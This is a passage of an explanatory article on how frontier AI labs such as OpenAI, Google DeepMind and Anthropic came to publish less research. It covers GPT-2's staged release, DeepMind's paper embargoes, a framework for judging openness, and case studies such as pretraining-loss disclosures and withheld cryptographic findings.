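# How closed frontier AI labs' research has become, and how many AI researchers work inside them

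## How AI companies came to publish their research, and then to publish less

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main ones in 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, August 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the rivals putting pressure on Google. Some counts also include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so any figure for "the frontier labs" depends on which companies are counted. Through the 2010s the leading companies published much of their research, often in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. They now disclose far less about how they build their best models.

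An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer works through a large body of data and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Rebuilding a model requires knowing its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), its training data, its training method and how much computing power, or compute, its training used.

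Companies make such work public in several forms. A paper is a written account of research, usually meant for a journal or conference where other researchers review it before acceptance. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before that review, or without it. A technical report is a company's own document on a model. The company alone decides what to include, and may leave out how it made the model. A system card, also written by the company, covers a model's tested abilities, its risks and the safeguards around it. In an open-weight release, the company puts the weights up for download so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, though the company may still keep the training data and code private. A company can also explain a method in full without releasing the weights.

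### Why companies published

AI companies took the habit of publishing research from universities. For about a decade, large technology companies drew academics away by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing, according to Albergotti's 2024 Semafor article, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. The promise mattered because researchers build their reputations among their peers through papers, and it worked on a large scale. By the early 2020s, about 70% of people with a PhD in AI were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier, as Eastwood reported in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

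OpenAI recruited on the same terms. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company, its founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that the company would share any patents with the world. In a private 2016 email quoted by VentureBeat, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Elon Musk, then its co-chair, that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI chose which emails the public saw, releasing them in March 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk. But because Sutskever was writing privately and was candid about hiring, the email is better evidence of motive than any announcement.

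Papers also earned a company standing in the field and supplied research to the universities it hired from. Jeff Dean ran Google's AI research department "like a university", according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, and his staff published nearly 500 studies from 2019 to early 2023.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the best-known paper from Google's open years, introduced a design called the transformer. The leading translation programs of the time mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step depending on the result of the one before. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which calculates for each word how much weight to give each of the other words. During training it can do this for all the words at once, so the work can be split across many processors and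 finished much sooner. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

"Attention Is All You Need" left out very little, and a competent outsider could have rebuilt the system from it. All eight authors did the work at Google. The paper describes the architecture layer by layer and names the public datasets, which had about 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French. It gives the settings of the training procedure, the hardware (one machine with eight graphics processors) and the training time (twelve hours for the basic version and three and a half days for the large one). It ends with a web address for the code.

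When Google published the transformer design, it gave the whole field, including its future rivals, the foundation for systems that now compete with its own. OpenAI based its GPT series on the design, and the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer.

### Safety as the first reason to hold back

OpenAI also announced in advance that it would publish less. Its 2018 charter sets out its principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

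The charter does not list commercial advantage among its reasons. OpenAI had already ruled it out on an undated mission page from when the company had a staff of 60. It promised there not to "keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns.

The founders had discussed the change before the charter existed. In the email to Musk, which Fortune (2024) dated to 2016, Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company neared its goal. He read the company's name as a promise that everyone would share in the benefits of the finished technology, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024). The later rivalry over chatbots therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI came to publish less, since its leaders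 foresaw some version of this within about a year of founding the company.

The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model, which is a system that can write because it has learned to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It justified this by quoting the charter's sentence about reduced publishing, but called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

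The following week, VentureBeat reported critics' objections that the wider community could not fully verify or replicate the results. OpenAI responded in part with what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying how people used each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's account. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under special agreements. Researchers at Cornell, for example, examined how readily people believed its text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda.

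Even before then, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for a model they had already described, because motivated people could replicate it.

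When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, with code and weights, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its staff had monitored public forums and found talk of spam and phishing but no working code, and they conceded that this method would miss skilled criminals or states. Seven years later, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) called the nervousness over GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but said it led to the company's strategy of iterative deployment, in which society adapts to each new level of capability. That strategy concerns product releases, and his principles contain no commitment to publish research.

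The dispute over GPT-2 was more about access to the model than about knowledge of how to make one. OpenAI continued to share much of that knowledge. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight versions of the model, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

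### Competition joins safety

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published three years later in March 2023, contained no such table. It described GPT-4, which scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, as a transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

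One graph in the GPT-4 report shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to disclose. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The graph shows that the prediction was accurate, which is a real scientific result. But its horizontal axis gives each run's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute GPT-4 took. OpenAI was more open about hazards, and published a long system card with the report that covered risks such as disinformation and weaknesses in cybersecurity. It also said it planned to show technical details to additional third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

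Competition was a new public reason for omitting details. Its influence is hard to judge because a wish to protect a lead and a fear of misuse justify the same omissions, and an outsider reading the report cannot tell which one decided any given case. Sutskever emphasized danger, telling The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research as it had, and that if AGI was going to be as powerful as the company believed, open-sourcing it was "a bad idea" (quoted in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*).

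Google's reported motive was commercial. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean told his staff that they had to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. According to a Washington Post story that Slashdot excerpted in May 2023, he said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. The account comes from two anonymous people who knew what he had said at the meeting. Taken literally, the rule delays papers on research that becomes a product and sets no publication date for other research.

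In April 2023 Google merged Dean's old group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, its London-based AI company, to speed up its work (Alba and Love, 2023). The combined division, Google DeepMind, later put a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

By February 2024 the restrictions had spread beyond one or two companies. Albergotti reported that the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. He named neither the firms nor his sources for this, so his report is better evidence about the direction of the field than about any one lab. He also wrote that when he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

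Companies still differed in how much they published. Anthropic told Albergotti that it remained committed to publishing all of its safety research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended and limiting their harm, but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Google shared little about the inner workings of Gemini. Meta was then the exception, publishing its research and making the weights of its Llama models downloadable. Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and had since co-founded Anthropic, was urging lawmakers to pay for public computing power. He warned that without it, a very small group would end up holding insights "that are hard to publish".

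Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in Albergotti's article that large technology companies were still publishing many AI papers, but that those papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. This complicates any attempt to measure the change, because a company can keep publishing many papers while leaving out what rivals and critics most want to read.

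## What it means for research to be open or closed

Closure means withholding research from people outside the organisation that did it. It is a matter of degree, because outsiders may be able to learn that a result exists but not to check it, reproduce it or build on it. Asking which of these things they can do is more useful than counting a company's papers, because a count cannot show how open the company is.

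### Four questions about a piece of research

To learn that a result exists, an outsider has to hear at least roughly what the organisation found. A company can share this much with little effort, but outsiders can't easily judge how often companies fail to do so, because they can't list results they have never heard of.

Checking a result means getting evidence for it that does not depend on trusting the people who announced it. Some results are much easier to check than others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using one of its models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient confirm who sent a message. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to a cryptography blog post, *some notes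 about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys and signs messages of their choosing. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up that takes expert work to confirm.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) call an experiment reproducible if other researchers can reach the same conclusions using what the original team documented and shared. They look for seven things in a paper: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in near-English), code, open datasets, how the researchers split their data for training and testing, the hardware, the software and the experimental setup. Not every paper needs all seven, and including them doesn't guarantee that the results can be reproduced.

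Sharing code seems to help a lot, though the evidence for this is thin. Coakley and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), against five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). With samples that small, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% and from about 15% to 58%. Larger studies that Coakley and colleagues cite show that code is neither enough nor always necessary. One team could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that came with it. Another researcher wrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of the papers.

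Cost also stops people from reproducing research. A university group may have every detail of a company's training run but be unable to pay for the computing. This limits who can take part in the field, but it doesn't make the research closed, because the company has withheld nothing.

Building on a result means using it in new work, for instance by adapting a model, improving a method or proving a further theorem. This requires access to the result in a usable form and permission to use it.

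A release can pass any of these tests and fail the next. Someone who reads an announcement may be unable to check it. Someone who runs the HAWK code can confirm that the attack works, but can't repeat the process of finding it with the model's help unless they have the model. Someone who reproduces an experiment from code with a research-only licence has no right to put that code into a commercial product. A release can also fail an earlier test and pass a later one, as when people adapt downloaded models that they could not have made themselves, which happens every day.

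### Five forms of closure

Companies withhold research by delaying publication, leaving out details, publishing selectively, publishing nothing, or refusing access to the model. One release can involve several of these practices, but they cause different harms and leave different evidence.

Delay means publishing finished research late. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is a planned delay. Google was also significantly late with the technical report and model card (a short document on a model's uses, tests and limits) for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments to release such documents. Delay does no lasting harm to the record, since the research eventually appears. But outsiders lose more when the field is moving fast, because a method that was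 new in January may be of little use to a competitor by July.

Omission means publishing a result without details a reader would need. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is the standard example. Omission mainly makes results harder to reproduce. It is also the easiest form to measure, because researchers can list what a full account would contain and mark what is missing. Stanford HAI applied such a list to 13 AI companies and found that only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data.

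Selective publication means releasing favourable results and withholding the rest. It is harder to detect because each published paper can be complete and honest. Suppose a company runs twenty independent tests of a safety technique that has no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the company could publish only that test, with all its code and data. An outsider who reran it on the same data would get the same result and wrongly conclude that the technique works. Only a new test, or knowledge of the other nineteen, would correct that mistake.

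Silence means that the company publishes nothing about the result. Outsiders can identify it only once it ends, through an announcement, a leak or a conversation with a former employee. Until then, they can't tell whether the company is staying silent, delaying publication or has no result. Meta came close to silence with Llama 4, for which it published no technical report, as Stanford HAI noted. But the model's existence was public because Meta had released it, so the case is better described as a very large omission.

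Refusal of access concerns the model itself, while the other forms of closedness concern knowledge about it. A company may keep a model entirely internal, let only chosen testers use it, or sell access to its answers while keeping the weights private. It can also restrict only some of a model's capabilities. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model broadly in September 2026, it planned to limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

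A lab can give outsiders access to a model without disclosing how it was made, and vice versa. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the full model. With GPT-4 it did roughly the reverse, selling access to the model without disclosing the method. Paid access lets outsiders test what a model does, but on the company's terms. If the company changes or retires the model, nobody can repeat the earlier tests.

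### Six hard cases

Some technical reports leave out training details, as the GPT-4 Technical Report did. Outsiders learned from it that the model existed and how well OpenAI said it did on exams. Once they had access to the model, they could partly check the scores by giving it similar exams. They could not rule out that it had seen some of the questions during training, because OpenAI disclosed too little about its dataset. They also could not reproduce the model from the report. They could build products on top of GPT-4, but the report did not describe its design in enough detail for researchers to improve on it.

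When a company releases a model's weights without its data or code, outsiders can still run the model on their own machines, test it in ways its maker never planned and retrain it for new purposes. For example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared how well open-weight models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with their final scores on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, which suggests that roughly half of the progress came from work done after pretraining. Ivanov was unsure whether the finding carries over to closed models, and he could not run the same test on them without their weights. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights what text a company trained on or how it chose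 that text. Stanford HAI calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses a good deal about its practices. It found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, "quite opaque".

OLMo 3 comes closest to full openness. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it in November 2025 with the weights, the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can check whether a test's questions appear in the training data before trusting the model's score on that test. Anyone with enough computing power can attempt the training run again or change one ingredient to measure its effect. The ability to change one ingredient matters a great deal for research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each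 year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on a set of tests from Ai2. They found that better data had made training about 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes about 3.7 times. They could not have separated the two effects with finished weights alone. Their largest training run used only about 10¹⁹ calculations, some thirty thousand times fewer than GPT-3, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

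An AI-generated proof can be open while the model that found it stays closed. Some of the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof contains the theorem and every step in a form that a small, well-tested program can check mechanically, which removes nearly all need to trust the company. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one that people care about, and *some notes about anthropics new results* warns that this often takes a human expert. Anybody can then rerun the check, and mathematicians can use the theorem in further proofs. But outsiders can't repeat the search for the proof without the model, and they can't learn from the proof how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. They may not even know which model it was. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post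 on the forum LessWrong, had to guess from the labels on an OpenAI chart which model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The guess was GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pretraining. So it makes sense to score the theorem and its discovery as two pieces of research.

That chart came from a rare disclosure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take −ln *p* each time, and average the results.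 A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so here it would be 2 and 1.)

Pachocki covered 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and outsiders used the numbers within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures, because the test text came from the company's own codebase. A check would be useful because OpenAI admits that the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, according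 to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubted this, but raised a separate concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. If a passage has a total loss of 100, the average loss per token is 1.0 when one tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens and 1.25 when another cuts it into 80, although the model has predicted the passage equally well.

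Even if every figure is right, the reason for the acceleration is open to dispute. gw thought it mostly reflected two years of ordinary research coming together in one model in about March 2026, after OpenAI had failed for a time to scale up its pretraining. Raschka wanted to see the loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to publish its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), remarked that labs rarely share such data. Each company's score depends on its tokenizer and test text, so the trend within each company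 is more reliable than a comparison between the two.

The last case is the least open. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms to keep the findings from people who might misuse them. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so the public can't work out how long they had been silent. They promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. How open research is can therefore depend on which outsiders are considered, since this work was at least partly open to one government but almost entirely closed to independent cryptographers.

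The companies did say that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Organisations can act on this by moving to the newer standards, as both companies are doing, but researchers have almost nothing to build on and cannot test the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had named HAWK and AES and described both attacks, neither of which affected any system then in use. Anthropic made these very different choices less than five months apart, apparently because the results differed in how much harm they could do, so neither "open" nor "closed" alone describes the company well.

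In the table, "partly" means that outsiders can do this for some of what the company claimed or made, but not for the rest.

| Case | Learn that it exists | Check it | Reproduce it | Build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report without training details (GPT-4) | Yes | Partly: test scores, through paid access | No | Partly: products, but not the design |
| Open weights without data or code | Yes | Partly: what the model does, but not how its maker trained it | No | Yes, if the licence allows |
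| OLMo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes |
| AI-generated proof with a Lean version: the theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the checker | Yes |
| The same proof: how the internal model found it | Partly: often not which model | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's record of pretraining loss | Yes | No | No | Partly: analysis of the trend |
| Joint statement on cryptographic weaknesses | Partly: no algorithms named | No | No | No |

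## What frontier labs withhold, and who decides

Managers at frontier labs decide which research to release, and they mostly follow internal rules. Some of the evidence about these rules comes from company statements. Much of the rest comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a little comes from researchers who explained under their own names why they were leaving. A company can describe its policy accurately but leave out how managers apply it, and an employee whose paper was refused may not know how typical that was.

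### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best documented. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder for its staff to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to a summary of the story in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

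The embargo seems fairly narrow. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as covering some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It would presumably not stop DeepMind from releasing research on protein structure, though the extra approvals might slow the release. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, so readily under the new rules.

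Accounts differ on whether six months is a fixed term or a maximum. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management holds papers for "up to six months", while most other reports give a fixed six months. If it is a maximum, managers have more discretion and may delay some papers by only a few weeks.

DeepMind also refused to publish some papers at all. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors. Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the lab was reluctant to release anything that might help a competitor or show Gemini's weaknesses against models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper "for general use now", according to the newspaper's report as quoted by Xataka On.

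DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in competitors' models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the research concerned OpenAI's models, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind withheld it to avoid appearing hostile. Protecting Google's technical lead can't explain this, because a paper about a flaw in another company's model need not reveal anything about how Gemini works. If managers block papers that embarrass Google and also papers that embarrass OpenAI, the published comparisons will tend to make everyone's products look better than they are.

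All these press accounts rely on one newspaper investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. The scientists were anonymous. Outsiders also don't have the titles of the blocked papers, so they can't tell whether managers rejected any of them for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence.

One signed account supports the general picture. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times story. He wrote in *career update* that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over the past several years, to the point where he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. He blamed a disagreement with the lab's leaders over how scientists should communicate results. In his view, papers shouldn't be promotional like a press release or hedged like a legal brief. His account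 concerns security and privacy research, and it suggests that the tightening began well before 2025 and affected more than papers on how to build Gemini.

DeepMind did not deny that its rules had changed. It told the Financial Times that it still shared a lot of research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The following January, Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, publicly acknowledged that commercial pressure was the motive for sharing less. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He was speaking about the industry as a whole and did not discuss particular papers.

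Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power towards Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. The change could affect publishing because whoever runs the lab has to balance its scientific reputation against Google's sales, and Kavukcuoglu has to do so without the title of chief executive.

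DeepMind has also been late with safety reporting it had promised governments at an international summit. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a preview in 2025 without a safety report, and published a six-page model card three weeks later. In an August 2025 letter, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

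### OpenAI

OpenAI has made few specific written commitments about publishing since it predicted in its charter that it would publish less. It decides case by case, and the results are sometimes surprising. In November 2026, for example, it released a pretraining-loss record that most companies would keep private.

OpenAI follows a more explicit rule when it decides on access to its models. When it announced limits on Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, for example, it said the model had reached a "critical" threshold in that area, according to Axios.

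In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the article.

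One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described in a farewell message to colleagues a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He had concluded that publishing high-quality research there had become difficult.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to these concerns on the company's internal messaging system, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He said that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and the leading one, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. He did not argue that the company should avoid hard subjects. OpenAI said publicly that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope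 to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society, as Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports.

Both sides could be right, because a company can give a team more subjects to study while becoming more reluctant to release unwelcome findings about one of them. Kwon's message may mean that OpenAI should pair bad news with proposed solutions, which would be reasonable and might improve the research. But it may also mean that a team can't report a problem until the company has a solution, in which case the worst problems may take longest to reach the public.

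The evidence for suppression is weaker than some headlines suggest. Four people perceived growing caution, and the company disputes their interpretation. In his quoted words, Cunningham describes a conflict of roles but does not allege that managers buried a particular result. A named paper and the date it was refused would be much stronger evidence. Still, he was on the team and was writing to colleagues who would have known if he was exaggerating.

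### Anthropic

Anthropic has the clearest stated rule of the large labs. It aims to publish its safety research and hold back work that makes models more capable. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. The following year, it told Albergotti that it held the work back because of competition.

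The rule is hard to apply because much research falls on both sides of it. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and then became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Anthropic decides for itself which category a finding belongs to, and outsiders cannot check the decision without seeing the unpublished work.

Anthropic tests whether its models can break cryptographic algorithms so that it knows what they can do before it releases them. These tests are safety research, but a successful one also demonstrates a dangerous capability. The distinction between safety and capabilities research therefore can't explain why Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July 2026 but withheld its newer methods in December.

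In the joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic defended the testing as best practice in cryptography, where people come to trust a system because it survives repeated attempts to break it. But cryptographers normally publish their attempts, because everyone's confidence in a system comes from other people's failures to break it. The two companies did the testing but suspended publication and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Outside cryptographers may therefore be unable to read the results or use the same companies' products to look for similar ones.

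Anthropic also limited the full version of Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for a similar reason, according to Sherwood News. It warned in May 2026 that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Meta used to be the large American company most committed to open research. Its research group FAIR, founded in 2013, routinely published papers and code. In mid-2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, brought the company's AI work, including FAIR, under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an open letter that July, he cited safety in saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta was already disclosing less by then, having released Llama 4 a few months earlier without a technical report.

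Musk's company xAI has released the weights of some older models after newer ones replaced them. In August 2025, for instance, it released the weights of Grok 2.5, a month after launching Grok 4, whose weights it kept. Releasing weights after a year or so costs xAI little, because few customers would pay for a model it has already surpassed. xAI also launched Grok 4 without a safety document, then published a model card in August.

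Chinese developers have often disclosed more about their methods. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives the number of parameters (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million processor-hours). OpenAI left such figures out of its report on GPT-4. DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model released the following month, explains how the company trained the model by rewarding correct answers and describes two approaches that its researchers tried without success. Companies rarely publish their failures, although doing so can save other groups months of work.

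But DeepSeek did not release the training data for either model or describe it in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. Stanford HAI's description of DeepSeek and Alibaba as opaque is compatible with their reputation for openness, because both companies have shared their weights and methods freely but much less of their data and information about safety testing.

### How a paper can fail to come out

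The accounts from DeepMind show roughly what can happen to a paper inside a lab, but not the exact procedure, so the order of the steps below is a reconstruction. In the hypothetical case below, a DeepMind team designs a new test of how easily people can trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, and finds that Gemini does worse than an OpenAI model.

A research project can end before anyone writes a paper. Teams working on commercial Gemini products get more resources than research teams, according to ITdaily, so a project may never get the computing time it needs. Researchers may also choose another subject because they expect the lab to refuse publication. In either case, there is no rejected paper for journalists to report on.

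Researchers who do write a paper need several approvals. Suppose three people must all agree, and each would approve 90% of papers. If their judgements were independent, about 73% of papers (0.9³) would pass, and with five reviewers about 59% would. Real reviewers often share opinions, so more papers would pass, but never more than the strictest reviewer would approve alone. Adding reviewers can therefore reduce publication even if nobody intends it to.

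A reviewer may also ask for changes, the obvious one here being to drop the comparison and publish only the design of the test. The paper would still be useful and honest, but its readers would not know that the team had found Gemini to be the weaker model. Changes in wording can matter too. Carlini's complaint about public-relations puff and legal hedging suggests that scientists and managers disagreed about how plainly a paper should state its findings.

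Managers may then decide that the work is strategic and impose an embargo. The team can't post a preprint during the embargo, and another group may publish the same idea first. That would hurt the researchers more than Google, since credit usually goes to whoever publishes first.

Finally, the lab can refuse permission to publish altogether. A researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some staff left DeepMind directly because of it. Leaving doesn't free them to publish the paper, because employers generally own their staff's research and confidentiality agreements continue after people resign. They can still write in general terms about why they left, as Carlini did, or do new work on the same subject elsewhere.

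Some work goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. DeepMind, for example, usually does not write papers about its practical safety work, because much of it applies known techniques to products and yields little new science. A count of everything a lab has not published would therefore overstate how much it deliberately withholds.

Anthropic and OpenAI sought a say over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

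### When a government asks

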